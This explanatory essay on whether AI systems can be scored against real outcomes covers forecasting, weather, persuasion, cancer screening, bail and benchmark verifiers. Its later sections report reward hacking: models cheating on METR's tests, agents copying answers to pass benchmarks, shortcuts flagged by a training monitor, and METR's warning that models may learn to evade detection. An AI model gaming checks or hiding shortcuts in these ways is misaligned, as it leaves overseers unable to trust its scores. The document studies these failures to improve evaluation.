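A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. That outcome doesn't depend on what experts expected, and observing it doesn't require a canary release. Outcomes in other fields are often available only years later, or only if somebody agrees to act on the system's advice.

### How to score a forecast

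One rainy day can't show whether 70% was the right number, so forecasting contests ask many questions and apply a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, defines as:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

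Suppose Ana gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and Ben gives it 60%. If the bill passes, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.16. If it fails, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If the true chance is 70%, Ana and Ben are both 10 points off and both have an expected score of 0.22. A forecaster who said 70% would have an expected score of 0.21. Every other forecast has a worse expected score, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

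The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's error. A system whose probabilities are more accurate than any person's therefore has a better expected score, even if every expert thinks its forecasts are absurd.

But luck makes small differences hard to detect. If every question were like the one about the bill, a perfect forecaster would need about 320 independent questions before their expected lead over Ana exceeded the usual margin of error. Against someone who was only 5 points off, they would need about 1,300. The score also doesn't show how much a forecaster could still improve, because nobody knows the true chances.

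### AI forecasters and the best people

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasters, or bots, with ten professional forecasters on questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, it compared the combined forecasts of the best bots with those of the professionals on 99 questions. On its scoring rule, zero means the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

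The professionals won by a small gap that chance could easily explain. Individually, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, but that ranking adds up points over all the questions, so it penalises anyone who skips some. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 questions but had a higher average score than six of the professionals.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and that the winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI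 forecasting company, compares tournament results like these to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

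Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the criticism is fair. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying matters less here than with a human answer key, because a system that copies the market can only be as accurate as the market. A system that consistently beats the market must be adding something.

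Some earlier claims of parity were based on questions that had already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* reported a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, against the superforecasters' 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research. The system's developers acknowledged that some of its search results may have leaked the outcome. A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Questions about the future rule out both problems, which makes the 2026 results more convincing. Those results suggest that the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people on short-term questions, but it is too early to say that the AI forecasters are better.

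### Weather

Weather produces far more outcomes than politics does, but weather researchers often score forecasts against an analysis rather than measurements. An analysis is a reconstruction of the atmosphere in which a computer model fills the gaps between observations. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores forecasts against a standard reconstruction called ERA5. Many AI models were trained on ERA5, which could favour them, so the researchers repeated the test with a second set of analyses and got broadly similar results. They note that both sets contain errors.

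The choice of labels can change which system looks better. ECMWF, the European weather centre, compared its AI system with its physics-based one and found improvements of up to 25% with the AI system. But in the first days of a forecast, the AI system can look worse when the labels are analyses from the physics-based system. This is probably because the analyses share some of the physics model's errors, which is the same problem of shared mistakes that arises with human annotators. The disadvantage mostly disappears when the labels are measurements from ground stations and weather balloons. The AI system still did worse on temperatures high in the atmosphere when compared with balloon data, though by less than the analyses suggested.

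*WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes Google's latest weather model, calls the gap between AI models and the European physics-based forecasts "generally quite large". Its tests include forecasts made in real time, so the weather being predicted can't have been in the training data.

AI hurricane forecasts can be compared with human ones, because specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast for each storm. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced storms by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics model. DeepMind's model was also more accurate than the official human forecasts. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*,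 describes an analysis of the whole season by a former branch chief at the centre. In that analysis, DeepMind's model predicted both the path and the strength of storms more accurately overall than any other computer model, though not for every storm.

Thirteen storms is a small sample, since forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) cites a DeepMind paper in which the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

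The human comparison is getting harder to make, though. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the centre's forecasters kept their predictions close to DeepMind's when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026. An official forecast that follows the AI can't show how well people would do without it. The centre could ask a few specialists to write unpublished forecasts without seeing AI output. This would preserve a human baseline without putting the public at risk.

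### Opinions and donations

A persuader succeeds if other people change their minds or their behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured both in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political instead. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

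The persuaders tried to change the participants' opinions and were scored on how far those opinions moved. The participants didn't judge who argued better, so an AI system can keep scoring higher even if none of them could recognise its skill, just as a drug can lower a patient's blood pressure even if the patient knows no pharmacology.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. They later had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was as high as the AI average.

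AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI was clearly more persuasive in these text conversations, probably because it could supply more information, not because each sentence was better.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Donating real money is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, but if one persuader convinced everyone to give the whole pound, a stronger one could not score higher.

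The result also depends on when the researchers measure it. They contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

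The same participants would have been poor judges of honesty. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion. So although a change of opinion is a good label for persuasion, it is a bad label for whether the conversation left anyone better informed.

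### Cancers that nobody saw

In medicine, doctors' decisions often determine which outcomes are observed. If the label on a mammogram is a radiologist's reading, an AI tool that finds a tumour the radiologist missed is marked wrong. A biopsy is a better label because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But women usually have a biopsy only if somebody saw something suspicious, so a scan with a missed tumour is labelled healthy. Manheim describes an AI system that detects cancers no human can see. It would score worse than people until the patients developed cancers that doctors could diagnose, and even then somebody would have to go back and check.

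Some researchers go back and check the earlier scans of patients with interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) describe how radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women with such cancers. Even with hindsight, the radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of them. An answer key based on these second readings would label all 82 scans clear. Some of those labels may be right, since a later diagnosis doesn't show whether there was a cancer to find at the time of the scan, and a fast-growing tumour might not have existed yet.

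An AI tool's score depends heavily on the choice of label. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested a commercial tool that rates scans from 1 to 10. The newest version gave the top rating to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. A test that included only cancers found at screening would make the tool look much better than it is. Although 44.5% is a large share of missed cancers, it doesn't show that the tool would have caught them, because many healthy women also get the top rating.

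### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers as its main outcome. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI tool marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and determined whether one or two of them should read each scan.

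There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. They couldn't show a reduction, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

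Screening found 80.5% of known cancers with AI and 73.8% without (sensitivity), a statistically significant difference. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

The sensitivity figures still depend on which cancers are known. Gommers and colleagues' percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The totals are about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest is probably cancers in the control group that nobody had found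 within two years. Some of those may have been dangerous and others may never have caused harm, so the extra detections aren't equally valuable.

MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can work with this AI tool without missing more cancers, even though some scans get only one human reader. It doesn't show how the tool would perform alone. At least one radiologist read every scan, and if the tool marked a real tumour but the radiologists dismissed it, the cancer counted as missed. A trial of AI alone would have to call women back based only on the tool's output. A less drastic design would give an extra scan to a random half of the women whom the tool rated as high risk but the radiologists cleared. If the extra scans found many cancers, the tool would have detected signs of cancer that the radiologists couldn't.

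### Bail and selective labels

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges who set bail in New York City. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score it against. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcomes of released defendants aren't a safe substitute for the missing ones, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the data, such as relatives who came to court in support.

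Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm jail the 10 it rates riskiest. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 fail to return to court and only 9 of the algorithm's 80 do, the algorithm has chosen better. Both groups of 80 were actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

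"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, where "crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court. The figure comes from a broader simulation that required estimated outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, so it rests on more assumptions than contraction, which uses only the outcomes of people whom judges released.

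Contraction can only add to the people the lenient judge jailed, so it can't test an algorithm's decision to release someone whom even the most lenient judge would jail. Manheim's example of an AI system that recommends a drug doctors believe is unsafe for a patient has the same problem. If some doctors prescribed the drug anyway, researchers could compare their patients with similar patients who didn't take it, but if every doctor refuses, its effects stay unknown even if the AI was right.

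Manheim's example of self-driving cars has the same gap. People can count accidents, and Manheim thinks these cars are already safer than human drivers. But the cars have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would be safer at much higher speeds. A test track could answer part of the question, but it would lack most of the dangers of real roads.

Forecasters face a milder version of this problem with conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the stock market. If that result doesn't happen, the forecast can't be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Conditional questions are often the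 ones decision-makers most want answered, because they concern the effects of a choice.

### When can a trial supply the missing outcomes?

A randomised trial can create outcomes that ordinary practice would never produce. Researchers randomly assign patients to get either the AI's recommendation or the doctor's, then compare how the patients do. The doctors only need to be unsure enough about which recommendation is better to let the trial go ahead, even if they disagree with the AI or don't understand its reasoning.

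Ethics committees generally require experts to be uncertain about which treatment is better before they approve a trial. If a system recommends a treatment that every specialist expects to kill patients, a committee will refuse the trial, usually rightly, because most such recommendations would be mistakes. Laboratory work, animal studies or a small trial in patients with no other options might create enough doubt to justify a larger trial, but this takes years, and nobody would do it for each of the thousands of unusual recommendations a system might make. The recommendations that experts reject most firmly are therefore the least likely to produce an outcome that can serve as a label, and they may include the ones where the system is furthest ahead of the experts.

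Some outcomes also take too long to measure. A trial of advice on preventing heart disease might take 20 years, and the AI system that gave the advice would be obsolete by then. Researchers can measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a randomised trial found that they increased deaths.

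Rare outcomes cause a similar delay. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, and self-driving cars have half as many. By the same calculation as for canary releases, the cars would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles before researchers could reliably detect the difference, even if they knew the human rate exactly. Researchers could compare minor crashes sooner because they are more common, but a system that is good at avoiding minor crashes may not be equally good at avoiding fatal ones.

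An outcome makes a good label if people can observe it, if it arrives while the answer is still useful, and if they can tell how much the system's decision contributed to it. People must also be willing to carry out that decision, at least in a trial. These conditions can hold for one question and fail for another in the same field. An AI forecast of tomorrow's temperature meets all of them. A projection for 2080 will be just as easy to check, but not for more than 50 years. If an AI system advised governments to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, they might refuse. Even if they agreed, it would be hard to tell how much the spraying had changed the climate, because no one could observe the same period without it.

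## Do environment checks hold up when systems optimise against them?

Suppose a company scores an AI support agent by how many customer complaints it closes. The company can count closed complaints without anyone judging the agent's replies, but the agent can get a perfect score by closing every complaint and solving none. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a verifier without doing the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including shortcuts.

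Reward hacking is the main objection to environment-based verification. People choose what to check, and a stronger system is better at finding ways to pass, including ways they didn't intend. Gaps in SWE-bench's tests let wrong patches through even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Training a model against such tests makes the gaps matter more, because it rewards any patch that passes, including wrong ones.

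### The Qwen team's four verifiers

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, states this objection in general terms. The team judges a verifier by three criteria. Scalability is whether it can produce enough verdicts for training without using too many resources. Faithfulness is how fully its verdicts reflect what the user wants. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay faithful on unusual outputs and while a model is learning to satisfy the verifier.

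The team says most verifiers meet only two of the three criteria. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language models can judge more of it at low cost, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. This seems to overrate the experts, who also miss faults they can't recognise.

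The team tried four kinds of verifier. It checked bug fixes with tests, after using a language model to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, as were the hardest items in ImageNet and SWE-bench Verified.

For web pages, the verifier was a language model with a checklist averaging 26 items. It ranked eight models much as people did (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.91) but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. When the verifier saw only code and screenshots, models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. This didn't happen when the verifier could see the results of software clicking through the page in a browser.

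The third verifier was the user. A language model labelled more than half a million turns of conversation between company engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval and 3.5% expressed approval. Training on these reactions raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The team considers users the most faithful verifiers, but users can only complain about faults they notice, so this method has the same limit as human labels.

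The fourth was an AI agent that inspected and tested whole programs written from a description. Early versions sometimes repaired a program before grading it or excused its failures. The best evaluator was given up to four programs for the same task, and about 70% of the time it picked the one that did best on the original project's tests.

### What the monitor changed

Tests show whether a patch works, but not how the model produced it. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor during training on bug fixes, which searched the record of each attempt for known signs of a shortcut and penalised any it flagged. The team kept adding new signs as they appeared.

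On average across three versions of SWE-bench, a model trained without the monitor passed the tests without being flagged on 40.22% of attempts, and passed but was flagged on 28.57%. With the monitor, the figures were 60.53% and 0.56%. The flagged share of passes therefore fell from about 42% to about 1%. The comparison seems to test only the monitor, although the introduction also credits the task screening.

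The overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A leaderboard that counted only passes would therefore have ranked the monitored model lower, although it solved far more problems without being flagged for a shortcut. Gaps in a check, like wrong human labels, can cause a better system to rank below a worse one.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the same monitor was used both to train the model and to measure the result. A shortcut the monitor couldn't detect would count as a clean pass, and training would have pushed the model towards such shortcuts. Some flagged passes may also have been deserved, since a model can look at something it shouldn't and still solve the problem itself. A second monitor not used in training would give a better measurement.

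### Does every fixed check eventually fail?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable, so verifiers have to improve too. The run without the monitor is good evidence that one fixed check failed for one model, because the pass rate stayed high late in training while the rate of clean passes fell sharply.

The general claim needs more evidence than this. A direct test would compare a fixed monitor with an updated one on models of increasing ability, but the team compared using a monitor with using none. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has some given property of behaviour. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case, because it can require each program to come with a proof that it is correct and reject any program whose proof it can't check.

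Some fixed checks also seem to remain reliable after large gains in ability. The rules that decide who won a chess game work as well for Stockfish as for beginners, and Lean's rules don't need to change when a better mathematician submits a proof. These checks test exactly what people want to know, as long as the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. The team's claim is more plausible for ordinary software and most other useful work, where a check tests only part of what people want.

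### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards those three attempts. The agent could have solved between four and seven tasks honestly, but nobody knows how many because it didn't try to solve the last three without cheating.

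The choice of how to count cheating mattered much more for Sol. METR's usual rule, which treats cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

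The choice also affects Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It would also be below Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder puts at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. So although an automatic check had scored every attempt, METR still needed other evidence to say how capable the model was.

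Cheating rates can also depend on how the evaluator words the instructions, so they aren't a fixed property of the model. METR warns that a lower rate in a later model might mean the model had learned to avoid detection.

### How common are shortcuts?

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks for misleading scores. An AI judge looked for evidence that the benchmark had made a shortcut available, that the agent had used it, and that the result had earned credit. A run in which the agent opened a hidden file but didn't use its contents would not count. This standard is stricter than that of the Qwen team's monitor, which flags suspicious behaviour whether or not it affected the result.

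The highest rate was on Frontier Science, a set of science problems, where the judge found a misleading score in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%). The benchmark was meant to test whether agents could work out the solutions themselves, but in most of these 331 runs the agent had found the paper the problem came from and copied the solution. There were 960 attempts in total, so about 34% of all attempts were misleading passes. AutoLab had a similar rate, 24 of 36.

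Rates in the other groups were much lower. For five of them, Shao and colleagues had picked runs that looked suspicious, and even there the rate was at most 21.7%. In the remaining nine groups, the judge found problems in 21 of 1,377 runs, or 1.5%. But 981 of those runs came from internal benchmarks, which may be better protected than public ones.

The true rate on Frontier Science may be higher than 67%. In a sample that people labelled by hand, the judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs that copied a source and 2 of the 12 that didn't. The sample is small, and GPT-5.5 was both the usual judge and one of the two models audited on Frontier Science.

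Shao and colleagues measure a shortcut's effect by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In the five cases where they had a fair comparison, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. In the most extreme case, a benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. Five cases are too few to estimate how inflated a typical benchmark score is, but they show that a shortcut can account for most of a high score.

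### Picking the best of many outputs

A system can exploit a verifier's mistakes without having learned anything about the verifier. Suppose it writes N answers to a problem and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. Let G be an answer's true quality and P the verifier's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, assume that G and P follow a joint bell-curve distribution and prove that:

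expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected highest P among N answers

The proof splits G into ρP, the part that P predicts, and a remainder unrelated to P. Choosing the highest P doesn't affect the remainder, which averages zero.

When choosing from 16 answers, a perfect verifier picks one that is on average about 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. A verifier whose scores correlate with true quality at ρ = 0.5 picks one about 0.88 standard deviations better. By exact calculation, it would need roughly 2,800 answers to match the perfect verifier. The approximation N^(1/ρ²), which holds only for very large N, gives 65,536 when N = 16.

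In this model, an imperfect verifier wastes effort, but choosing from more answers never makes the result worse. Quality falls only if the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern that selection can exploit. Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a fall in a simulation with short arithmetic programs. They defined a program's true quality as the share of eight inputs for which it gave the right output. One verifier predicted quality from the operations in a program without running it. Its choices improved up to about 512 candidates, but with 2,048 candidates their average quality was 0.10, compared with 0.83 when programs were chosen by running them.

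That collapse didn't recur in a larger simulation with about ten billion possible programs. The weak verifier's choices levelled off. A stronger verifier's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, but reached only 59% of the quality achieved by running the programs. Of the ten predictions registered before this replication, five held, one held partly, three failed and one had an invalid test. The stronger verifier's result counts somewhat against the Qwen team's claim, because a fixed verifier stayed useful under all the optimisation pressure the experiment could apply.

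Real language models showed a milder version of the same effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged solutions to a set of Python problems without running them. Its choices achieved 84% of the best possible test results when it chose between two solutions, and 73% when it chose among 32. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. Choosing the solution with the highest score favours those the judge overrates, so results can fall even when nobody tries to deceive the judge.

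### Is reality a proxy too?

Reddy M and Karmakar propose scoring systems against outcomes instead of using judges. They argue that reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted". A system would state its reasoning as claims with probabilities, and a predictive model would give each claim a provisional score. Once the outcome was known, a strictly proper scoring rule would give the claim its final score, and the result would be used to correct the predictive model.

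They tested part of this idea by training a small language model on the Python problems with four different rewards. With a fixed reward model, which predicted test results from features of the code, the predicted score rose to 0.62 while the actual test score fell from a peak of 0.62 to 0.06. When they regularly updated the reward model with real test results for 10% of recent attempts, the final test score was 0.40. It was 0.29 when the updates used an AI judge's estimates instead, and 0.46 when the test results were used directly as the reward.

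This is useful evidence that occasional checks against real results can keep a reward model accurate, but each figure comes from a single training run. The run rewarded directly by tests also ended well below its peak of 0.69, so flaws in the reward model can't be the only reason scores fell. A warning signal meant to detect reward hacking had almost no correlation with it (0.06).

A larger problem is that these experiments treat a set of tests written by people as reality. If a program passes the tests but has a fault they don't cover, the experiment records a success. The comparison shows that running tests beats guessing their results, but it can't show whether the tests captured what the programmer wanted.

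Outcomes outside software have the same weakness. A trial can settle a forecast that a drug will lower blood pressure within eight weeks, but people decided to measure blood pressure rather than survival, and to do so over eight weeks rather than ten years. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts even when people have chosen a poor question.

Reddy M and Karmakar accept part of this, saying that settlement "relocates" trust to the measuring equipment and to the rules for choosing and settling claims. They also warn that a system could make outcomes easier to predict by interfering with them. For example, a support agent that earns points for predicting which complaints will stay open could leave those complaints open. Replacing an expert's opinion with an outcome is an improvement, but people still have to choose a proxy.

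### Robots that pass the check

Robotics has the same problem, even though the outcome is physical. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 150 verifiers for robots and compared their availability and credibility. Availability is how early and often a verifier can give verdicts, and with how few resources. Credibility is how much can be inferred about the task from a high score. They grouped the verifiers by whether the judgement comes from people, fixed rules, trained models or the robot's own model, and found that credibility falls as availability rises. They describe this as a general pattern in the literature and didn't measure it on a common scale.

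Rules can give strong guarantees, but only if they represent the task correctly. A rule might count a robot as successful if a cup is on the shelf at the end, even if the robot smashed two glasses on the way. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks with a separate safety check, robots that complete more tasks aren't safer. A score based only on completed tasks would rate those robots as better.

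They found little evidence on what happens when training pushes a robot to exploit a learned verifier. All the accuracy figures in their survey came from behaviour that nobody had selected to fool the verifier. So the Qwen team's claim remains largely untested in robotics.

### Unrecognised and unspecified

Human labels miss what people can't recognise, such as a winning chess move that a grandmaster sees but marks down. When a robot smashes the glasses, anyone watching would see the problem, but an environment check misses it if people only mentioned the cup when they wrote the rule.

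Human labels tend to make the score too low for a system that is better than the labellers, while environment checks can make it too high for a system that passes them with work nobody wanted. The reverse can happen when a system copies labelling mistakes, which raises its score, or when a test accepts only one of several valid solutions, which can lower it.

A missing rule is often easier to fix than a failure to recognise a correct answer. The Qwen team notes that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Someone who sees the broken glass can add a rule about it, but a grandmaster who doesn't understand a winning move can't improve the answer key just by looking again.

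Both limits apply when an output passes the check and people can't see what is wrong with it. The earlier payment bug would be an example if the code passed every test and no programmer at the company could follow it. Nobody would have specified a test for the bug or recognised from reading the code that one was needed.

### Does combining checks help?

Using several checks can help a lot if they make different mistakes. Suppose tests accept 10% of wrong patches and a reviewer accepts 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of wrong patches pass both. If the reviewer misses everything that the tests miss, 10% still pass both.

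Even independent checks become weaker when a system can make many attempts. If each wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing both checks, and the system submits 100 different wrong patches, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or not telling the system which ones passed.

Checks are likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same description of the task. If the description omits the rule that each customer pays only for their own order, the tests, the checklist and the AI judge may all fail to check it. Using similar models can have the same effect. In one of the Qwen team's experiments, the same model wrote programs and graded them to select training data. Training on the selected data gave slightly better results than training on a random sample of the same size (23.5 against 21.6 on the team's benchmark), so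 the grades were useful, but a model may still miss a requirement when grading if it overlooked it when writing the program.

The evaluator must also decide what to do when the checks disagree. If a solution has to satisfy both the tests and an expert, a correct solution that the expert can't understand will fail, so the benchmark is again limited by human judgement. If satisfying either is enough, the system can exploit whichever is weaker. Often a better option is to use the expert's doubts to design another test, such as the earlier script that makes two payments at once.

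Evaluators can also keep some checks out of training. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring a robot before and after training, both with the verifier used in training and with a panel of verifiers that the robot has never trained against. They then calculate:

share of the gain that transfers = gain on the panel / gain on the training verifier

If the training verifier's score rises by 30 points and the panel's by 12, the share is 0.4. The other 18 points may be reward hacking, or real progress that the panel doesn't measure. A share close to 1 is reassuring only if the panel makes different mistakes from the training verifier. Developers also have to avoid using the panel to choose which version to release. If they train 50 versions and keep the one the panel scores highest, they will tend to pick a version that the panel overrates, as the judges did with the Python solutions.
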